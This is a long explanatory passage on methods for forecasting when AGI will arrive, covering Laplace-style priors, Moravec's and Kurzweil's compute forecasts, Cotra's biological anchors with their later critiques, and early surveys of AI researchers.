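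Yudkowsky argued that a researcher who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years off or fifty. He did not conclude that "fifty years" really means two, since people also said that flight was decades away when it really was. One reader of his essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, the player expects to need twenty more. Yudkowsky added that the people who know most about a problem determine when it is solved, so everyone else will tend to overestimate how far away the solution is.

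His two cases support slightly different lessons. Wilbur made his remark after a summer in which the brothers' glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That winter they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements, which let them calculate how a wing would perform. So he made the failed forecast before they had reliable knowledge of wings, and they flew two years after they gained it. This fits the claim that predicting when an invention will arrive requires a theory, and suggests that the theory may come too late to give much warning.

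Fermi, by contrast, gave a 90% probability that a chain reaction was impossible. That left a 10% chance that it was possible, so the outcome does not refute his estimate. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, their colleague Isidor Rabi told Fermi that 10% was not a remote possibility if it meant that they might die of it. Fermi could not have said when a chain reaction would happen, but Rabi thought the 10% was reason enough to take the danger seriously.

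Both inventions also came sooner than their inventors expected, and Yudkowsky could have chosen others, such as fusion power, that didn't arrive early. Two cases cannot show how often experts predict an invention too late or too early.

Another reason he distrusted confident claims that AGI was distant was his suspicion that they were not based on any model. At a conference where a panel of prominent researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other involved Winograd schemas, sentences that require general knowledge to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were getting 50% to 60% of them right, and the panelist felt confident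 that they would not reach 80% or 90% in that time. They reached 90% in 2019, some months after the two years were up. The panelist's prediction was therefore correct, but it did not mean that the ability was far off.

Yudkowsky, like the sceptics, does not put a date on AGI. He wrote that nobody could, and that confident predictions about the timing of big developments are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He argued that to know AGI is decades away, people would have to know which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard each will be to obtain. According to the no-theory argument, people lack this knowledge.

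In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2023) used the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He said that people had applied it to AI timelines for years, arguing that because nobody has any idea when AGI will come, there is no need to think about it yet. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written on the blog Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI and that human extinction was only one distant possibility among many.

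Alexander tried to find a sound version of Cowen's reasoning and could not. If each of a hundred possible outcomes gets a 1% chance, the answer depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the outcomes. Base rates also give conflicting answers. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Posters on the forum LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's comparison with one of its own.

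Alexander's criticism also applies to people who expect AGI soon, because uncertainty about the date doesn't support that view either. Any claim that AGI is near or far needs further evidence, and the dispute is then about that evidence.

### Whether any probability is justified

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against probability estimates about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The paper is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They recognized only three ways to persuade a doubter that a probability is sound: induction from similar past events, deduction from a trusted model, and the judgment of someone with a good track record. They argued that all three fail for extinction. Some of their objections apply to AGI dates more than others do.

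Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's crash risk from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar events to count for extinction caused by AI. AGI has somewhat closer precedents, since research fields have often set out to build something ambitious, and historians can find out how long they took. The comparison is still loose, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject it. They deny that past upheavals such as the industrial revolution are evidence about the possibility of developing superintelligent AI.

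Narayanan and Kapoor's example of deduction is the risk from asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts much larger than any they have seen. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some forecasters assume that an AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption, and the estimates of how much computation the brain does, far shakier than anything in the asteroid model. This objection applies fully to AGI dates, because these forecasters make the assumption in order to date AGI.

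The remaining basis for a forecast is judgment. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which group to trust, because ordinary forecasting does not reveal who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1%. A judge would have to compare around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better Brier score.

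This difficulty is much smaller for AGI dates. Forecasters who disagree about AGI by 2040 mostly give probabilities like 20% and 70%, rather than one in a hundred and one in a million. Their scores on other questions can show whether they tend to say 70% when 20% would be right, though skill on those questions may not carry over to AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object less to forecasts of AGI's arrival than to forecasts of extinction. They think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others. Their main objection to forecasting AGI is that nobody agrees on what it is. When they wrote, more than 1,300 Metaculus users had collectively given a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought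 it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they considered a weak test.

Their argument is also about what governments may do. A government that restricts what people may build should be able to justify itself to them, while someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation. But a student deciding whether to train as a translator has to choose anyway, and a rough estimate may be better than none, even if she could not defend it in public.

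In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He grants that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available on catastrophic risk, but points out that analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not ask for probabilities at all. AGI forecasters could take a modest step in this direction by giving a range of dates and showing which assumption produces each end.

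### Counting the years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each year she learns only how much work has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability she could reasonably give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

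The simplest way to answer is to use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For something that has failed to happen *n* times in a row, his rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen next time.

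Davidson counted each year of AI research as one attempt. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66 and the chance of another failure was 65/66. Each further failure lowers the chance of success slightly. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is therefore

65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. That leaves a probability of about 20% for AGI by the end of 2036.

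Davidson then showed that the 20% depends on an absurd starting point. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, which implies that someone in 1956 should have expected even odds of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the assumed length of an attempt. It is 83% if each attempt lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. Alexander recommends 50% for a statement about which one knows nothing, such as "bloxors are greeblic". Applying that advice to dates raises the same problem, since nobody can consistently give 50% both to success in the first month and to success in the first year.

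Davidson's remedy was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*X*, then in the version he prefers the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*). With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, and the probability of 16 more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

which leaves about 4% for AGI by 2036. The same calculation gives these results for other starting points:

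| Chance of AGI in the first year | Years of research for an even chance of AGI | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% |

To choose between these rows, Davidson looked at how long other hard things have taken. He listed 11 major scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Because successes are easier to remember than failures, he used them to make a conservative estimate of 1 in 300. Notable mathematical conjectures pointed to about 1 in 170, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building an AGI. Developments that transform work and society have been so rare that he put an upper limit of about 1 in 130 on the chance of one in any year. He settled on a range from 1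 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

These figures treat every year alike, although AI research was far larger in 2020 than in 1956. When Davidson counted researchers' working years as the attempts, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted increases in computing power instead, it rose to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow greatly by then. He combined the versions using weights he chose by intuition, and reached a final estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

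This concedes a good deal to the sceptics. The first-year chance affects the answer more than anything else, and it comes mostly from judgment. Davidson calls his arguments for it "fairly weak" and thinks that reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of at least three in either direction. His estimate will not satisfy anyone who insists that a probability must follow from the evidence, as an insurer's does. Critics could also answer his comparisons with their own, as Alexander described.

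But the calculation does rule out some answers. Suppose a sceptic, relying only on the long record of failure, gave AGI by 2036 a chance of 1 in 10,000. To get that figure from yearly attempts, she would have to believe that in 1956 the field needed about 160,000 years of work for an even chance of success. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries has no reason to be surprised that it took more than 64 years. Deutsch's six decades without AGI are therefore weak evidence that it was still far off in 2012, unless one already expected it to arrive quickly.

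The claim that nobody can justify a probability is right about precise numbers but too strong about rough ones. A range of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036 is imprecise, but it would be enough for a government to conclude that it should neither count on AGI by then nor ignore the possibility.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's model, called the method useless because AI research has no identifiable first attempt, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of identical attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple version's. This answers the objection to the model's structure, but leaves the objection that nobody knows what probability to put into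 it.

A more serious weakness is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence of what AI systems can do, so the woman in isolation never learns about it. If she is still isolated at the end of 2026 and hears that AGI has not arrived, she will count six more failures. If each year counts as one attempt and the first-year chance is 1 in 300, her probability of AGI by 2036 will have fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. Over the same period, most people who were following AI moved their forecasts earlier. Davidson presented his result as a starting point that should be adjusted for other evidence, most obviously trends in the technology.

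### Trends without a theory

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He had only a handful of data points and no theory to explain the rate. He extended the trend from about 60 components to 65,000 in 1975, which was about right, and then revised the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years gives 109 billion in 2022, and Apple's M1 Ultra, which joins two chips in one package, had 114 billion that year.

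Moore's law is a counterexample to the premise that predicting when an invention will arrive requires a theory and a known path. Engineers in 1971 did not know how their successors would make a chip with a billion transistors, and many of the necessary inventions did not exist. A forecaster could still have said roughly when such a chip would appear. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested simple extrapolation more broadly, using past costs for more than fifty technologies. They found that they could estimate in advance how large the errors would be, and that the errors grew with the length of the forecast. Forecasters can use such estimates to justify a probability without understanding the inventions behind the trend.

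Understanding the theory doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Physicists in the 1950s understood nuclear fusion well, and in 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than is needed to heat it. Physicists could therefore measure how far each experiment fell short. Also in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a controlled way to release fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid.

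Trends also end, and Popper warned against confusing them with laws, since a trend that has lasted for centuries may change within a decade. Brooks gives the example of Apple's music player, the iPod, whose maximum storage grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, doubling almost every year. By 2017 the same growth would have produced a device with 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone then had 256. The trend stopped once a player could hold all the music anyone was likely to want. Moore's law lasted longer partly because chipmakers treated it as a schedule and spent whatever was needed to meet it.

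Forecasting AGI has a further problem, which Evans describes with his rocket. Moore was predicting the same quantity he had measured, so a forecaster can read off his line the year when a chip will have a billion transistors. AGI is not a point on any scale that people have measured for long. Scaling laws have the same problem, because nobody knows what level of prediction error an AGI would have. Someone who extended Moore's line in 1976 could have made a fair estimate of how powerful computers would be in 2000, but to forecast AGI she would also have had to decide how powerful a computer it needs.

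## Forecasts from computing power, 1976 to 2021

The roboticist Hans Moravec took that figure from the human brain. He argued in a 1976 essay that weak computers were holding AI back, and over the following years he developed this argument into a method for forecasting when AGI would arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, extends the trend in how much computing a given sum buys, and finds the year when an affordable machine would match the brain. Critics could dispute specific numbers in such a forecast, instead of objecting only to the forecaster's confidence, as they had to with Simon and Minsky.

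### From the retina to the brain

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because engineers had already written vision programs that did a similar job.

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
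- A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, whose chess chips worked at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue was roughly Kasparov's equal, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he had no independent evidence for that fraction.

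The scaling from retina to brain is also imprecise. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons instead of size would reduce the estimate a hundredfold. But if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error moves the date by only about ten years. This made the method attractive, since a forecaster could know very little about the brain and still get a fairly narrow range of dates, provided the trend continued.

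A personal computer of the late 1990s ran roughly 300 million instructions a second, so it needed about 18 doublings to reach 10¹⁴. Moravec reported that computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, 18 doublings from 1998 would end in 2034, 2025 and 2016 respectively. He expected $1,000 machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

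He was right about the hardware. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that does about 10¹⁴ operations a second for $2,000, which is roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. The match with his forecast is imperfect because the card has to be installed in a computer and reaches that speed only on some kinds of calculation.

Moravec's AGI dates were also steadier than some accounts suggest. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that in 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010 and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. But in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with the brain's computing power, which he then estimated at 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a personal computer to match it by 2030, and robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038, close to the date he gave in 1999.

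### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Chips could do 2 billion such calculations a second in 1997, and he assumed that their capacity would double every year. After 23 doublings, a personal computer would match the brain's power in 2020. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶, kept the 2029 date, and named 2045 as the year of the "singularity", the transformation that Allen and Greaves later disputed.

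In 2020, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of the computing power that Kurzweil had predicted in 1999. He also expected much of the software to come from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain, but developers got most of the way to his goal without doing that. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, but Kurzweil's prediction is still undecided under the terms of his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which require judges to interview each candidate for two hours. His date of 2029 looks much more plausible than it did in 1999, but this only weakly supports his method, because two of the reasons he gave for the date were wrong.

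Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted since about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the 2020s. At the end of 2011 he gave a probability distribution for its arrival with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which implies a median of about 2027. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which used one network to describe images, hold simple conversations and control a robot arm, came closest to this in 2022, more than two years after his eight years were up.

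| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Hardware due | AGI due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | supercomputer by 2010, personal computer by 2030 | about 2038 | hardware came early, AGI date open |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | 2040 | hardware came on time, AGI date open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 machine in 2020 | 2029 (Turing test) | hardware late, date open |
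| Legg, 2011 | none given | none given | mode 2025, mean 2028 | mode has passed, about half the probability remains |

The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with what most people would have said at the time. That seems fair, but none of the dates for AGI itself has been confirmed, and people remember these three forecasters partly because their dates now look plausible.

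### Hardware without software

Allen and Greaves's objection to Kurzweil, that fast computers are not enough without the right software, applies to Moravec too. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, but nobody could make them think. Moravec recognized this gap in *Rise of the Robots*, where he described the challenge as programming general-purpose computers to match a largely special-purpose brain.

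Moravec argued that the software would follow the hardware, as it had in robot vision. With a million instructions a second, a program could track a white line, and with 100 million it could follow a road. More power also changed how people made programs that read printed text. At first, people built detectors for parts of letters by hand. Once computers passed 100 million instructions a second, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs later learned everything from examples. Moravec expected learning to take over more of the programmer's work as computers grew, which describes well what happened after 2012.

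Moravec's brain estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second covered the computing power needed to run a mind, but not to train one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which would have taken Moravec's $1,000 machine more than 6,000 years. He did foresee training on factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power, but even one of those would have taken six years.

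He also thought that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. But developers can copy a trained model and sell its use to millions of people, which justifies a far larger budget. A better forecast would have to estimate how much training would cost and how much someone would pay for it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

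In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of that year, and when a developer could afford them. She called a model transformative if its copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model is not quite AGI, though people usually quote her dates as AGI dates.

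Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built her main estimates from a product of three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that a machine would be ten times less efficient, so it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to handle as much material as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of reading.

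The number of training examples needed depends on the size of the model. From the ratio of computation to size in existing networks, she estimated that a model doing 10¹⁶ FLOP a second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then used a scaling law to estimate how much data a model of that size would need.

The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer almost immediately, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible. In the middle of her short range, an example lasts about 30 seconds, and her estimate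 works out at roughly one example per parameter:

10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³² FLOP

That was about 300 million times the training compute of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Medium and long horizons gave two more estimates, and Cotra added three based on other ways of asking how much computation had gone into making a human mind. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists her medians and weights:

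| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with examples lasting years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
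| Neural network, long horizon | examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than any of the anchors suggests | – | 10% |

A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about ten thousand to get her lifetime figure, partly because engineers' first designs are usually much less efficient than nature's. She was right that the unadjusted figure was too low. Google's PaLM language model, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, was not transformative.

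For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each did about as much computation as a nematode worm.

### From a FLOP estimate to a year

Cotra then asked when a developer could afford these amounts, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and algorithmic progress.

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers measure it by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much computation successive methods need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Forecasters often combine such gains with hardware growth into a measure called "effective compute".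 Davidson gives an example in a summary for Open Philanthropy, where one FLOP with 2025 software may do the work of ten with 2020 software.

Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a transformative model than on a narrow, well-defined task that researchers could optimize directly. She assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years. Her main assumptions about cost were:

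- In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and this amount doubles every 2.5 years until it approaches a limit of 10²⁴.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and this budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy.

The medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP by 2025. The largest budget in 2025 buys 10⁹ × (4 × 10¹⁷) = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of about 19 million.

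After that, the budget grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, the computation a dollar buys grows by 1.32, and the computation required falls by 1.32. The gap between what developers can buy and what they need therefore shrinks by a factor of 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.46 a year. At that rate, a 19-million-fold gap closes in 18.6 years, and developers can afford to train the model in about 2044. The spending limit starts to restrict the budget only a year or two before then, so it hardly changes the date.

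The full calculation used wide distributions instead of single values for the requirement and combined all the anchors. It gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

These probabilities depended heavily on Cotra's choices. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her best guess was 18% by 2036, while her conservative and aggressive settings gave 2% and 45%. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her estimates were still changing and that many inputs were uncertain. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, which she attributed mostly to further thought and discussion rather than new events.

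### Whether the anchors constrain the answer

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, so the brain's consumption doesn't show how much a machine needs. He thought the same was true of computation. How much an AGI needs depends on how it works, so forecasters who don't know how it works can't infer the amount from an animal.

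He also expected researchers to change their methods. If existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, many capable people would look for better ones in the meantime, and would probably find some. Either way, AGI would arrive before Cotra's median date. *Biological Anchors* (2022), by Scott Alexander, paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate showing AGI to be 30 years away.

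One of Cotra's defenders, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions her report explicitly did not make. For example, Cotra had not claimed that developers would necessarily build transformative AI by training one huge model with the methods of 2020. She was estimating when that approach would become affordable, and a better method might be found sooner.

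Her defenders also said that the same calculation, done in earlier years, would still have given about 2050. If so, her method does not always put AGI 30 years away, but this consistency does not show that the date is right.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard but still found the anchors useful as limits. This is a better defence, but the limits are far apart. Developers have already passed the unadjusted lifetime figure without producing AGI. The evolution anchor is more believable as an upper limit, because a blind search using that much computation did produce human intelligence. Under Cotra's assumptions, developers could not afford that much computation until late in the century. Knowing only that AGI would probably arrive before then would do little to help a planner judge whether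 to expect it in 2030 or 2060.

Other critics objected to the way Cotra combined the anchors. The anchors are rival theories of what training requires, and at most one can be right, so averaging them does not reduce random error as averaging several measurements of one quantity would. The economist David Roodman, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, asked how to reconcile such large disagreements and preferred a single framework. In his version, training a network corresponds to an animal's learning, and researchers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution. Cotra's weights can still legitimately express uncertainty about which theory is true, but only if the theories are plausible and the weights are sensible.

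### The input that was wrong

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He concluded that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and hardware prices but badly wrong about algorithmic progress. She had assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later measured the gain at about 200% a year, or roughly a tripling.

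Cotra's figures gave 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, close to the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4 that year. But five years of better methods make each FLOP worth about 4 times as much if the methods improve by 30% a year, and 243 times as much if they improve by 200% a year.

According to Alexander, Cotra erred because she relied mainly on the AlexNet study, the only recent measurement she had. Later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. By 2012 researchers had already made many of the easy improvements on problems like AlexNet's, while the most advanced models had far more room to improve. Cotra also lowered the measured rate when she should have raised it. She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

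Alexander reports that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year overall, while Cotra had expected 3.6. The table below applies different growth rates to the medium-horizon anchor, starting from the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The anchor requires 100 billion times as much.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expectation, as Alexander reports it | 3.6 | 2040 |
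| The same, with the AlexNet rate left unadjusted | 4.7 | 2037 |
| The same, with algorithmic progress as Epoch AI measured it | 8.3 | 2032 |
| All inputs as measured | 10.7 | 2031 |

The year in the first row is earlier than the 2044 calculated above because it assumes constant growth, whereas Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025. Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for eight of the nine years between the first and last rows.

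Some readers had questioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whose main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing, noted that this forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, correctly guessed that progress would be faster. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which understated the uncertainty in the results. A range wide enough to include a tripling each year would have put the probability of AGI before 2030 above 8%.

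Alexander argues that the choice of anchor mattered much less. He says that using only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date as Cotra got from all of them. He also thinks experience has ruled out horizons of seconds, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. But he confuses the length of a training example with the length of a task that a trained model can complete. Language models trained largely to predict the next word can complete long tasks, which is, if anything, evidence for Cotra's shorter horizons.

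*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply posted on LessWrong, argues that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, and that 169 pages of careful modeling should not obscure this. Multiplying five rough guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, can be expected to give a result within a factor of about five of the correct answer. This does not hold if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, and the reply takes the evolution anchor's dependence on nematodes as a sign that some of Cotra's guesses had none.

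The same reply argues that a change of method did speed up progress, as Yudkowsky had expected. GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier model in the series had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Part of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Alexander regards this as a bend in the trend, not the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind.

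Their disagreement is hard to settle because an analyst can, in hindsight, count almost any new technique as algorithmic progress, and therefore as growth in effective compute. Effective compute helps forecasters only if they can estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, and that was the estimate Cotra got wrong. Yudkowsky's general expectation that AGI would come sooner has held up better than Cotra's median, but he gave no full distribution to score against hers.

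Alexander says that the corrected model gives a date of 2030. That date comes from a later model by Davidson, who extended Cotra's approach by adding AI systems that help with AI research. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, which moved its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to support with evidence. Better data on compute and algorithms therefore accounts for only part of the shift from 2040 to about 2030.

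Crox also expects physical compute to grow at its recent pace only until about 2030, because continuing after that would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centers. If AGI needs much more effective compute than developers have by then, it will arrive later than it would have if the growth rates of the early 2020s had continued, unless algorithmic progress speeds up enough to compensate.

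## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2024

Cotra's date depended on weights and growth rates that she mostly chose herself. A forecaster can rely less on one person's judgment by asking many researchers when they expect human-level AI and combining their answers. This method requires no theory of intelligence or estimate of the brain's computing power, but it assumes that the researchers have some idea of how far the field still has to go.

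In 1972 Donald Michie, who founded AI research at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at the adult human level. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50. The median answer was 50, which meant 2022. No computer met that standard in 2022, so the respondents who chose more than 50 were right. The median was still far closer than Simon's deadline of 1980, and the answers support Muehlhauser's view that the famous optimists did not speak for the whole field.

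### Dates that people volunteered

Few surveys followed Michie's for more than thirty years, so anyone studying AGI forecasts had to collect dates that people had published for their own reasons. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, collected 95 published predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date about 20 years away is soon enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone can check it. If people gave about the same number of years in 1965 and in 2010, the number probably depended little on the state of the technology. The paper also tested the popular suspicion that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, and found no support for it.

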